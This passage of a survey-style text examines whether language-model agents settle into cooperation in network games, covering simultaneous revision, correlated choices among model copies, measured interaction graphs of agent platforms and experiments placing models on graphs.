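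When agents write their successors' strategies, selection is only one cause of change. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, kept the better-earning half of each generation and let new agents write strategies after seeing the survivors'. Cooperation rose over ten generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell with GPT-4o. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that the models may have drifted in those directions as they rewrote the strategies, so its own experiment includes a condition without selection. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) similarly distinguishes simple programs, which copy successful parameters with small changes, from language models, whose adaptation also depends on their built-in tendencies and the prompt. An owner who asks a model to improve on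 a rival's instructions may therefore get instructions that reflect the model's own defaults.

Selection can also act on whole groups. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Celiktemel and colleagues, *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents*, in which prompts evolved towards defection when selection acted on individual agents and stayed prosocial when it acted on groups. Competing owners have little reason to select groups, because each owner wants the agent that earns it the most. A marketplace operator might do so by running many separate groups of agents and giving the most productive group's instructions to the rest.

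## Whether agents change course independently

Even agents that always choose the best response to their neighbours may never settle, because each choice is best only if the neighbours don't change theirs at the same time. In the model of Sysi-Aho and colleagues, players take turns, so their neighbours never do. Deployed agents need not take turns. Many run on the same few models, and scheduled jobs can start thousands of them in the same minute.

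### Everyone at once

Best responders who all revise at the same moment can switch back and forth forever. The table shows what each player expected and what it got on the eight-neighbour lattice when everyone starts by cooperating in the snowdrift game with T = 5, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0:

| Round | Everyone's action | Payoff each expected | Payoff each got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | – | 24 |
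| 2 | Defect | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperate | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | Defect | 40 | 0 |

Players average 12 per round in the cycle, but they would average 21 in a fixed pattern where every second row cooperates. The cycle occurs at any temptation *r* between 0 and 1. At *r* = 0.95, an observer who saw only the long-run average would record 50 percent cooperation and might consider that a success.

Agents that all revise at once can keep switching together between cooperation and defection even when they start with a mix of actions. The players in *Memory-Based Snowdrift Game on Networks* start at random and revise together, so those with a memory of one round are simultaneous best responders. On the four-neighbour lattice at *r* = 0.4, large patches of neighbouring players were still switching between defection and cooperation after 8,000 rounds. Scale-free networks showed similar swings. Players with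 longer memories avoided them because they chose each action with a probability proportional to how often they remembered it. A player who remembered one round of each action, for example, was equally likely to cooperate or defect.

Qiu and colleagues prove that players who simultaneously best-respond to their neighbours reach either a resting state or a two-round cycle within a number of rounds proportional to the number of links. The resting states are the same whether players move simultaneously or in turn, so the earlier limits on the share of cooperators still apply to any population that comes to rest. The only difference is that a population moving simultaneously may cycle instead of coming to rest.

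Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, asked how common such cycles are. They studied games that have a potential, as the snowdrift game does, but drew its value for each combination of actions at random. They proved that with two players and enough actions, simultaneous best response almost always ends in a two-round cycle, with a 95 percent chance of reaching it in about ten rounds. The players alternate between two mismatched outcomes, though they would reach an equilibrium if only one of them switched. A pair in the snowdrift game does the same when it alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

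With three or four players and 50 actions each, simulated play usually reached an equilibrium quickly. This gives little reason to expect the same on the lattice, where players have only two actions and all face the same payoffs, so everyone in a neighbourhood can have reason to make the same switch at once.

### Random revision needs separate draws

Sysi-Aho and colleagues expected, in a note, that the oscillation would occur if players revised together and that a small enough switching probability *p* would damp it. Roca and colleagues later let players revise together with probability 0.1 and found the same levels of cooperation as when players revised one at a time.

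When two linked players both defect, each would do better by switching, but damping means that each does so only with probability *p*. If exactly one switches, the pair stays there, because neither would gain by switching again. If neither switches, nothing changes. If both switch, they both cooperate, and each would again do better by switching. If the players draw independently, the chance that exactly one switches is 2*p*(1 − *p*) per round.

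Now let the draws have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The chance becomes

2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ).

The average number of rounds until the pair settles is 1 divided by this chance:

| Switching probability *p* | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 51 | 67 | 505 | Never |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.7 | 20 | Never |
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 7.4 | 56 | Never |

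A moderate correlation slows the pair down a little, but no choice of *p* helps if the two draws always agree.

Players with more neighbours have to revise less often for play to settle. In *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games*, Penna and Viennot (2016) studied players who each try to match the majority of their neighbours. Play settles in a reasonable time if every player revises in each round with a probability slightly below 1/*d*, where *d* is the largest number of links any player has. On the eight-neighbour lattice, that means less than one round in eight. If the probability does not depend on *d*, play can take exponentially long to settle. The results also cover players who want to be in the minority, as snowdrift players do at *r* = 0.5, and a similar bound holds for other potential games.

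The proof relies on independence in the same way as the two-player example. Two linked players who match will stop matching only if exactly one of them switches, and Penna and Viennot calculate the chance of that by treating the two draws as independent.

Copies of one model may not meet this condition. If two copies start in the same minute, read the same instructions and decide by reasoning whether now is a good time to switch, they will tend to reach the same answer. This puts ρ close to 1 even if each copy switches only one time in ten.

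### When a shared clock protects cooperators

Simultaneous updating can have the opposite effect on imitators, preserving cooperation. In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance reran Nowak and May's model with a single defector at the centre of a 99-by-99 grid of cooperators. When all players updated simultaneously, cooperators and defectors formed an intricate symmetrical pattern after 217 generations. When players updated one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations, and any starting pattern with at least one defector ended the same way.

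Huberman and Glance argued that the members of a social system rarely all update at the same time, so we can learn little about such systems from results that depend on their doing so. But this objection holds only for the small range of games that Roca and colleagues identified, which includes the one Huberman and Glance tested.

Delay had a separate effect. Cooperation survived when players updated one at a time using old scores, and longer delays led to more cooperation. An owner who compares agents by last month's earnings is also relying on old scores.

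Some agents do update at the same time. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, simultaneous updating can be realistic where delays make neighbours respond to the same situation. Agents that all reprice after a daily data release would be an example.

### Copies that need to differ

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether copies of a model can choose different actions when that gives a higher payoff. The study ran 13 models in about 53,000 one-shot games without communication. Two were hosted commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and the other 11 were open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each copy knew that the other players ran on the same model and was told to maximise its own reward. Scores range from −1 for the worst possible joint payoff to 1 for the best, with 0 for the payoff in the game's worst symmetric equilibrium.

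In the anti-coordination game, where both players gain by choosing different actions, several open models scored below −0.5, including Gemma 3 12B, which did well in games that reward matching. In chicken, most open models scored near zero, while both hosted models stayed well above zero.

The anti-coordination scores are the better test for the lattice. In a snowdrift game, the joint payoff is the same whether one player shovels or both do, so two copies that both cooperate can score high, even though best responders would not keep cooperating with each other.

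The hosted models also did well at anti-coordination, which is harder to explain. If two copies get identical prompts and each independently picks the first of two actions with probability *q*, they differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than one half. To differ more often, they need a cue that distinguishes them. Sinishaw and colleagues describe the copies as Players 1 and 2, and those labels would be enough if the copies saw them, but the paper also says the copies had no player index. The scores therefore show either that good models can choose different actions when they have a cue, or that the games contained one by accident. They are weak evidence that identical agents can do so without a cue.

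Larger groups did worse. The team games had four to six agents, and only open models played them. When agents had to avoid crowding a resource and had two actions to choose from, eight of the 11 models scored below zero. In the best-shot game, where one contributor is enough, no model scored above zero.

Similarity between agents can help them cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. If an agent faces a copy that will make the same choice, both will cooperate or both will defect, and mutual cooperation scores higher. Most of the open models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in this game, where mutual defection scores 0. Agents that don't choose independently could therefore sustain cooperation in a game where independent best responders would defect. But the experiment had no condition in which the models thought they faced a stranger, so some of this cooperation may be their default behaviour.

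### How often copies give the same answer

A larger experiment separates similarity that models show anyway from similarity that they choose. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 301 people and 16 language models to name things like a city, a colour or a positive number. One group only had to give a valid answer. Another got a reward for giving the same answer as a partner, and a third for giving a different one. Each model answered each of the 12 questions 50 times under each condition. These are the average rates of agreement:

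| Pair | No reward for either | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models' written reasoning in the third condition was mostly about finding obscure answers, which fit the task, but copies of a model often settled on the same one. Agreement ranged from 11 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 93 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The data are from November 2025, so they do not cover the latest models.

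The experiment shows that copies remain too similar even when they have many ways to differ and a reason to do so. The 27 percent does not translate into a rate for the snowdrift game, because an agent there can only cooperate or defect and has no obscure option to choose. Even two perfect coin-flippers would agree half the time.

Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed agreement by only about two percentage points in either direction. This makes it less likely that copies cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma because they reasoned about their shared identity, though the two results come from different games and mostly different models.

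### Crowding in repeated games

Agents that meet repeatedly could use past rounds to spread out. In Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), *Crowded at the Frontier*, 11 agents played a minority game, in which each picks one of two sides and only those on the less crowded side win. Winners gained a point and losers lost one. The agents saw the winning sides of the last three rounds and their own recent choices and results. Some ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The researchers ran 100 rounds at a time and analysed the last 50:

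| Pro agents out of 11 | Pro payoff per round | Flash-Lite payoff per round | Correlation between Pro agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 | – |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 | – |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 | 0.22 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 | 0.25 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – | 0.16 |

Eleven agents choosing independently by coin flip would each lose about 0.25 per round. Groups of only Flash-Lite agents did about as well, and their choices were almost uncorrelated. Groups of only Pro agents did clearly worse. A single Pro agent seemed to have an edge over the smaller Flash-Lite model, but six Pro agents together formed the majority they were trying to avoid.

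This pilot used one pair of models, one prompt and two or three runs per row, so the single Pro agent's advantage could be noise. The loss with six Pro agents is more convincing, but it does not show that their reasoning about the other players backfired. Chong and colleagues calculate that a shared rule that ignored the other players would have produced nearly the same loss.

Mori and Johnson (2026) used a related puzzle, the El Farol bar problem, in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*. In this problem, going to a bar is worthwhile only if few enough others go. Their agents decided each round whether to request a unit of a limited resource. In the comparison with four agents and a capacity of two, requests exceeded capacity in 72.5 percent of rounds with larger models and 53.8 percent with smaller ones. If four agents decided by flipping coins, requests would exceed capacity 31.25 percent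 of the time.

Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning made the agents move together, but frequent, independent requests could explain the overloads more simply. Four independent agents that each made a request 74 percent of the time would also overload the resource in about 72 percent of rounds. In separate runs where three agents shared a personality prompt, the correlations between agents were mostly small, around 0.06 to 0.14 by the paper's measure of diversity. The 43 runs varied the personality prompts and the method of adding randomness along with the model, so they cannot isolate the effect of model size.

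Agents can thus be too similar because they switch at the same times, as the Pro agents did, or because they all lean towards the same action all the time. Separate random draws would help with the first problem but not the second, since agents that all request too much will still overload the resource.

Correlation between agents matters more when more of them share an outcome. Mori and Johnson show that if *N* agents have pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their total demand is 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent agents. At ρ = 0.16, the variance is about twice as large for the eight neighbours of a lattice player and about 160 times as large for 1,000 agents on one service. The correlations measured so far would do limited damage on a lattice, where each agent responds to a few others, but could cause large swings in a shared queue.

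### Ways to restore independence

Using models from different vendors has the best experimental support. In the monoculture experiment, it cut agreement from 27 to 8 percent when models had a reason to differ, but 8 percent is still twice the human rate. The benefit may also shrink. Chong and colleagues cite work by Ross and colleagues in which the actions of different models became more correlated as the models became more capable.

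There is weaker evidence that private context makes agents change course independently. Agents for different owners have different instructions and histories, and each agent on a lattice sees a different set of neighbours. Ballestero and colleagues imitated this by giving copies the age, occupation and other traits of 50 real participants. The copies became more like people but were still clearly worse at differing from each other, and the personas did not help pairs drawn from all the models. In the minority game, each agent could see its own record, yet the Pro agents' choices stayed correlated.

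Sampling noise, the randomness in how a model generates text, helps somewhat. The temperature setting controls this noise, and raising it to its maximum in the monoculture experiment made copies agree less, but people still did better. Three models were left out because their output became unintelligible at extreme settings. Mori and Johnson report that reversing 15 percent of final decisions kept choices more random than changing the temperature did.

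Giving each agent a random number does not ensure that agents act independently, because they can ignore it. Chong and colleagues put a private number between 0 and 1 in every agent's prompt. The correlation between Pro agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 with two agents and from 0.25 to 0.09 with six, but hardly changed with three. Six Pro agents still did worse than the Flash-Lite agents, though only one run tested this. Pro's choices matched a simple rule, picking side A for numbers below one half, only 58 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance.

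A definite procedure works better. When Ballestero and colleagues had models list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies agreed 12 percent of the time. An owner can go further and let ordinary software decide whether the agent may revise in a given round. If each owner's software draws its own random number, the draws are independent even when the models are identical, and Penna and Viennot's result applies to best responders. They also prove a faster bound for players who want to match their neighbours and who announce intended switches beforehand. Each player can then lower its switching probability when many neighbours are about to move. Both results are mathematical guarantees that assume every owner follows the procedure.

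Owners may not choose the revision probability that suits the population as a whole, because agents that revise slowly have an advantage in the snowdrift game. Slow revision prevents the oscillation, but if two owners both choose a probability of 0.001 per round, their agents will defect on each other for about 500 rounds on average before one switches to cooperating.

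## What the interaction graphs of deployed agents look like

Under Penna and Viennot's guarantee, the limit on how often agents may revise depends on how many links the best-connected agent has. On the eight-neighbour lattice, the limit was one round in eight. On Moltbook, a Reddit-like website where AI agents post and comment, the best-connected agent had 16,879 links in February 2026. By the same rule, every agent there would have to revise less than once in 16,879 rounds for the guarantee to apply.

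Three studies measured Moltbook's interaction graph within days of the site's launch in late January 2026. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the first three and a half days. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) uses data collected on 2 February, and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses data up to 4 February. All three draw a link from each commenting agent to the agent it answered.

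Calin (2026), in *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks*, mapped the trust links among 626 agents on the Pilot Protocol, a private communication network for agents, on 11 February. Two agents form a trust link by completing a cryptographic handshake, which they must do before they can contact each other. Calin's company, Vulture Labs, develops and runs the network, so it benefits from the paper's claim that most of the agents found and joined the network on their own. Calin acknowledges that people deployed some of the agents for testing and that the data don't show which ones.

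| | Lattice, 8 neighbours | Moltbook, Holtz | Moltbook, Li and colleagues | Pilot Protocol, Calin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10,000 | 5,981 | 22,021 | 626 |
| Mean links per agent | 8 | 23.5 | 19.0 | 5.0 |
| Most links | 8 | – | 16,879 | 39 |
| Average local clustering | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Links returned | All | 20% | 13% | All |

### Links without payoffs

In the lattice model, a link means that one agent's action changes what another earns, but a comment on Moltbook may change nothing for the recipient's owner. About a third of the messages in Holtz's data were exact duplicates, many of them advertising a cryptocurrency. A trust link on the Pilot Protocol lets two agents communicate, but the data do not show whether they ever did.

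Agents can also affect each other's payoffs without exchanging messages. The agents in Anthropic's job queue competed for the same bandwidth, so an accurate interaction graph would link each of them to all the others, even if a graph of their messages had no links.

Payments are better evidence of a shared payoff, and the newest data on them run to 23 June 2026. Ling and colleagues found that x402 payments on the Base blockchain formed separate stars, each centred on one operator, rather than a marketplace. The Gini coefficient, which ranges from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one party has everything), was above 0.98 for both payers and recipients. But most of these payments were fictitious or internal, so the stars mostly show how operators move their own money, not how competing owners' agents deal with each other.

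No published data set appears to record the graph the lattice model needs, but the measurements still show which departures from a lattice are likely.

### A few agents with most of the links

In Li and colleagues' data, the median agent had 5 links, close to the number each agent has on a lattice, but the mean was 19 because a few agents had thousands. Holtz's data have a higher mean of 23.5 when incoming and outgoing links are added together. Holtz reports 11.7 because the paper counts them separately. The typical agent in Holtz's data received comments from six others and commented on only one.

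The agent with 16,879 links probably got most of them by commenting on other agents' posts. The agent that Li and colleagues rank as most influential received comments from only 1,244 others, and some agents commented on a very large number of posts.

Links were spread much more evenly across agents in the Pilot Protocol. Calin reports a mean of 6.3 links per agent, but this includes 401 links from agents to themselves, each counted twice. Without them the mean is 5.0. Both agents have to accept a trust link, which may be why no agent had more than 39.

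A star shows what a hub does to the snowdrift game. Put one agent in the centre, link it to ten others (the leaves), and use the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0. Each leaf has only one neighbour, so it does the opposite of the centre. Play can come to rest in two ways, as on Bramoullé and Kranton's star:

| Who cooperates | Cooperators | Centre earns | Each leaf earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
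| The centre | 1 of 11 | 10 | 5 | 60 |
| The leaves | 10 of 11 | 50 | 1 | 60 |

The probability of each outcome depends on the temptation. Suppose everyone starts by defecting and the agents take turns in random order. The centre is equally likely to move after any number of leaves from zero to ten, and every leaf that moves before it switches to cooperation. If only a few leaves have switched, the centre cooperates too, and those leaves return to defection. Otherwise the centre keeps defecting and all the leaves end up cooperating.

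| Temptation *r* | Centre cooperates if at most this many leaves do | Chance that only the centre ends up cooperating | Average share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 | 8/11 | 31% |
| 2/3 | 3 | 4/11 | 61% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 1/11 | 83% |

On the star, a stronger temptation to defect produces more cooperators, whereas on the lattice and in a well-mixed population it produces fewer. The temptation leads the centre to defect, and the leaves then have no better option than to cooperate. An owner whose agent is a hub can gain a lot from this, so a high level of cooperation may only mean that many small agents are cooperating with a hub that defects.

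The Pilot Protocol's graph is even enough that the lattice result would largely hold if its trust links carried payoffs. At an *r* above 0.975, even the agent with 39 links would cooperate only if none of its neighbours did. The 560 agents with at least one partner have 5.6 on average. If they all started by defecting and took turns in random order, the earlier argument for uneven networks implies that at least 15 percent would cooperate on average.

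The star has two outcomes partly because each agent must either cooperate or defect. Misiak and Dziubiński let agents choose how much to contribute. An agent's best reply is 1 − *δy*, or zero if that is negative, where *y* is its neighbours' total contribution and *δ* is how well their contributions substitute for its own. For any *δ* between 0.1 and 1, the ten-leaf star has only one equilibrium, in which every leaf contributes 1 and the centre contributes nothing. At *δ* = 0.5, for example, if the centre contributed 1, each leaf would still contribute 0.5. Their total of 5 would be more than enough for the centre to stop contributing, and the leaves would then raise their contributions to 1.

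Misiak and Dziubiński also show that a graph's summary statistics don't always capture what makes play slow to settle. A star of five agents has the same eigenvalues (numbers that summarise a graph's structure) as a ring of four agents plus one unlinked agent. Yet when *δ* is close to 0.5, play on the ring takes much longer to settle than play on the star. Even on a line of only five agents, about a fifth of 10,000 simulated runs were slow to settle.

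### Similar clustering, different neighbourhoods

The measured graphs resemble a lattice only in their clustering. An agent's local clustering is the share of its neighbour pairs that are linked. On the eight-neighbour lattice, 12 of the 28 pairs are linked, so local clustering is 0.43. The averages for Moltbook and the Pilot Protocol lie between 0.37 and 0.54.

But Holtz also reports a second measure for Moltbook, which is only 0.043. It takes every pair of neighbours that each agent has, pools these pairs across all agents, and gives the share that are linked to each other. Agents with many neighbours contribute far more pairs, so they dominate this measure, while the local average counts every agent equally. On the lattice both measures are 0.43, and on the Pilot Protocol they are nearly the same, at 0.37 and 0.38.

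Average local clustering and the pooled measure can differ widely on the same graph. In one example, a hub is linked to 100 agents, which are also linked to each other in 50 pairs. Each of the 100 has two neighbours, the hub and its partner, and these are linked, so its local clustering is 1. The hub's local clustering is about 0.01, because only 50 of its 4,950 pairs of neighbours are linked. The average local clustering is 0.99, but the pooled measure is 0.03.

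Hou and Ji compared Moltbook with random networks in which each agent had as many incoming and outgoing links as it had on Moltbook. Moltbook had higher clustering but fewer connected groups of three agents, although the count of groups comes from a sample of 5,000 agents. Neither result suggests that neighbourhoods overlap as they do on a grid.

This difference matters most in the stag hunt, where clusters of cooperators can take over a lattice. Take the earlier example with S = −0.6 and T = 0.2, in which a player cooperates if more than 43 percent of its neighbours do, and again let a third of players cooperate at the start. On the graph with the hub, the hub's starting action largely decides the outcome for all 101 agents. If the hub starts by defecting, partners who both cooperate will continue to do so, but cooperation cannot spread from one pair to the next and usually stays at about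 a third. If the hub starts by cooperating, every other agent has at least one cooperating neighbour out of two and will cooperate when it revises. As long as about 15 of them revise before the hub does, the hub keeps cooperating and everyone else joins it.

In the snowdrift game, the advantage of a chessboard pattern is that every link joins a cooperator to a defector. This is impossible in a clustered graph, which contains triangles of agents that are all linked to each other, because at least two of the three agents in a triangle must take the same action.

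### Links in one direction

Link reciprocity, the share of directed links that are returned, was 0.197 in Holtz's data and 0.129 in Li and colleagues' data. Holtz cites reciprocity of 0.3 to 0.7 for some human social networks. Because a mutual pair contributes two returned links, the share of linked pairs that are mutual is lower than the reciprocity, at about 11 percent in Holtz's data and 7 percent in Li and colleagues' data.

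The two Moltbook figures differ partly because the platform grew quickly. The later data contain nearly four times as many agents, many of which had little time to receive or return a comment. The samples also differ, since Li and colleagues used only English posts by agents they could identify, while Holtz could retrieve at most 1,000 comments per post. The largest hub explains little of the gap, because removing it would raise the lower figure only to about 0.14, even if nobody had returned any of its links.

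The type of link makes a much larger difference to reciprocity. On the Pilot Protocol, every trust link is mutual because the handshake requires it. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) put 50 agents with personas and memories in a simulated world with a public feed, group workspaces and private messages. The agents had no task and could contact anyone. Reciprocity in private messages averaged 0.82 over ten runs. Low reciprocity on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that agents avoid two-way relationships, since people can also comment on a stranger's post without expecting an answer.

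One-way links matter because the potential that guarantees an end to best-response play exists only when links run both ways. Suppose three agents each need a clean data set. Agent 2 can use agent 1's, agent 3 can use agent 2's, and agent 1 can use agent 3's. Each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and that of the agent before it. In the snowdrift game, each wants to do the opposite of that agent:

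```
Agent 1   Agent 2   Agent 3
   C         D         D       agent 3 switches
   C         D         C       agent 1 switches
   D         D         C       agent 2 switches
   D         C         C       agent 3 switches
   D         C         D       agent 1 switches
   C         C         D       agent 2 switches
```

The last switch returns the agents to the actions in the first line. At every step exactly one agent wants to switch, so no order of moves can avoid the cycle. If all three start with the same action, the first switch puts them in the cycle. The cycle exists for any temptation *r* between 0 and 1. Half of all actions in it are cooperative, but no agent can rely on another to keep cooperating.

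One-way links do not always have this effect. If they never form a loop, the agents that depend on nobody settle first, then those that depend only on them, and so on. A loop with an even number of agents can also settle, with every second agent cooperating. Whether agents settle therefore depends on how the one-way links are arranged, which a single reciprocity figure does not show.

Rokade, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Network Games*, made agents ignore small gains so that play would settle even with one-way links. Their agents choose from a continuous range of actions. When an agent switches actions, the change in a potential function can still match the agent's gain to within an error α. If agents switch only for gains larger than α plus some small amount, every switch raises the potential by at least that amount, so switching must eventually stop. At that point, no agent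 can gain much more than α by changing its action.

In tests on 100 networks with 100 players each, the modified rule always settled, after 851 steps on average. Ordinary best response settled within 10,000 steps in 89 percent of the trials. These networks were almost symmetric, with an average α below 0.0001.

A hub can make the guarantee useless. With actions between −1 and 1 and links of equal strength, α equals the largest number of unreturned links that any player has. On Moltbook that number is probably in the thousands. An agent with five neighbours and no preference of its own for either extreme could gain at most 10 by changing its action, so it would never move.

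Cooperation can also disappear entirely when agents ignore small gains. If the three agents above ignore gains of 1 or less, play can stop with one of them cooperating, but it can also stop with none, because an agent gains only S − P = 1 by cooperating when the one before it defects. At *r* = 0.95 and *b* = 1, the gain is only 0.026 per link, so even slight reluctance to switch could leave everyone defecting.

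### Neighbours who play different games

Owners can also differ in their costs and benefits, so two linked agents may be playing different games. *Network games with heterogeneous players* (Cao, Sánchez and Zhang, 2026) gives every player its own payoff table. Agents with stag hunt payoffs are coordinators, those with snowdrift payoffs are anti-coordinators, and those with prisoner's dilemma or harmony game payoffs are committed to one action.

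Cao and colleagues prove that a resting state exists if any one of three conditions holds. The first is that no coordinator is linked to an anti-coordinator. The second is that every coordinator has enough neighbours that are coordinators themselves or are committed to the same action. The third is that the anti-coordinators can be split into two camps, one for each action, so that each member has enough neighbours in the opposite camp or committed to the opposite action.

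In a large, sparse random network that mixes all these types, a resting state almost certainly does not exist. The proof needs only one small group of agents somewhere in the network:

```
always cooperates --- anti-coordinator --- always defects
                             |
                        coordinator
```

Suppose the anti-coordinator chooses the opposite of what most of its neighbours choose. Its two committed neighbours choose opposite actions, so the coordinator's action determines the majority, and the anti-coordinator does the opposite of the coordinator. The coordinator's only neighbour is the anti-coordinator, so it copies that action. The anti-coordinator then switches again, and the two keep switching forever.

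The theorem sounds worse than it is for an owner elsewhere in the network. Two agents may keep switching in one corner while nearly everyone else has settled. To find out when the whole population swings, Cao and colleagues approximated its average behaviour with differential equations. Lasting cycles in these equations require the number of links between coordinators and anti-coordinators to exceed

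2√(links among coordinators × links among anti-coordinators).

Suppose coordinators and anti-coordinators are equally common and there are 1,000 links among them. If partners match at random, about 250 links join two coordinators, 250 join two anti-coordinators and 500 join one of each. The limit for mixed links is 2√(250 × 250) = 500, so random matching is on the border. Population-wide cycles can occur only if agents deal with the other type more often than they would by chance. This could happen in a marketplace where the buyers are mostly of one type and the sellers mostly of the other.

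Cao and colleagues also consider agents that sometimes fail to observe a neighbour's action. An anti-coordinator that sees only one neighbour does the opposite of that neighbour, so the agents can all stop switching only if every anti-coordinator differs from all its neighbours. This is impossible when three anti-coordinators are all linked to each other. In that case individual agents keep switching, although in the simulations the overall share taking each action stays close to a steady average.

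### When agents can leave

The last property of the lattice is that neighbours never change. The Moltbook and Pilot Protocol studies cannot test this, because the first covers only the platform's opening days and the second is a single snapshot. The simulated world of Alisch and colleagues offers better evidence. Its agents contacted many others in the first hours and later kept up with only a few. The researchers tracked every pair that had ever been in contact from hour to hour:

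| State of the pair | What happened in the next hour |
|---|---|
| In contact for less than seven hours in a row | 57% fell silent and 4% reached seven hours |
| In contact for seven hours or more | 81% stayed in contact |
| Silent after earlier contact | 1.4% resumed |

At these rates, a pair in the first state could expect about one more hour of unbroken contact, and a pair in the second about four. If each hour were a round of the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, cooperation would be worthwhile for pairs that expect at least one more round. New contacts would barely meet that condition, and established ones would meet it easily.

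The world had no payoffs, so the agents did not choose partners on that basis. Pairs whose first exchange showed similar and unusually strong emotions were 1.24 times as likely as average to stay in contact, while similar personalities made little difference. Agents running on other models behaved differently, and those on Gemini 3.8 Flash kept more partners. Alisch and colleagues expect a shared task or competition for resources to produce broader networks, so their figures are a poor guide to how long competing firms' agents would stay in contact.

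Agents can discourage defection by leaving partners that defect, even if nobody keeps records. Suppose cooperators in this prisoner's dilemma drop any partner that defects. A defector that can find a new cooperator at once earns T = 5 every round, more than the R = 3 it would earn by cooperating. If finding a new partner takes one round, in which it earns nothing, it averages 2.5. More generally, a patient agent earns less by defecting and moving on than by cooperating if the search takes more than T/R − 1 rounds. Platforms that make it easier to find partners may therefore weaken cooperation, even though they also help cooperators replace a bad partner.

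In the snowdrift game, a myopic agent has no reason to leave a defector, because it earns 1 by cooperating with the defector and 0 while it has no partner. A patient agent might accept earning 0 for a round to find a partner with whom it earns 3, so the threat of leaving works only if the defector believes its partner looks ahead. Weidenholzer reports that in the stag hunt, mobility helps mainly by letting cooperators find each other.

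The lattice result can still be a reasonable guide if agents revise their actions much faster than they change partners, since play on the lattice settles after a few switches per agent. Agents that revise their actions every minute could settle before their partners change, but agents whose owners update them once a month might never settle.

Existing platforms let agents choose partners. An x402 buyer pays for each purchase separately and can go elsewhere for the next one, and a Pilot Protocol agent can decline a handshake. But alternatives may be hard to find despite the many listings. Ling and colleagues counted 25,163 resources in the main x402 catalogue that accepted payment on Base, but the payments for these went to only 811 recipients, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. When they contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, only 52 percent responded with a request for payment.

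A buyer also needs to know which alternative is trustworthy. ERC-8004, a standard launched in January 2026, lets agents register an identity on a blockchain and lets their clients leave public ratings. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined its records on three blockchains up to 13 May. They looked for Sybils, which are accounts that appear independent but act in coordination:

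| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 74% | 59% | 91% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once Sybil reviews are removed | 16% | 78% | 87% |
| Median cost of manipulating a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The standard prevents an agent's registered owner from rating it, but the owner can open another account for less than the price of a stamp and rate it from there. Until that changes, an agent that wants to leave a bad partner has to judge the next one mainly by dealing with it, so it is safer to start with a small order.

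## Experiments that place language models on networks

No public data set records both whom deployed agents deal with and what they earn, but researchers can set both in an experiment. Five studies had language models play a game with their neighbours on a graph and compared the results across different graphs. Four mainly used the prisoner's dilemma, and the fifth mainly used payoffs on the border between it and the snowdrift game. Two of the five also ran the snowdrift game. Best responders would defect in the prisoner's dilemma on any graph, so cooperation in that game must come from something other than best-response updating.

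### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a ring

The oldest study, *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024; published in PLOS ONE in 2025), repeats the ring experiments of Rand and colleagues with language models in place of people. Each player chose one action for all its neighbours. Groups of eight played with either fixed or shuffled neighbours, and groups of 25 played the same nine combinations of neighbour count and benefit-to-cost ratio as the online workers had. Every condition ran five times.

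GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time, whatever the number of neighbours or the benefit. In the groups of eight, its cooperation also rose and fell every second round, unlike people's. An average near 50 percent therefore does not show stable cooperation, since players who alternate or toss coins would produce the same average.

GPT-4 cooperated most with two neighbours and a high benefit. It cooperated less as neighbours were added, especially where the benefit-to-cost ratio was no higher than the number of neighbours. People had shown roughly the same pattern, so the paper's title fits GPT-3.5 better than GPT-4. But defectors earned more than cooperators in every condition, so GPT-4's cooperators did not get the protection that clusters give in Nowak and May's model. GPT-4 also cooperated more when neighbours changed every round than when they stayed the same, the reverse of what people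 did.

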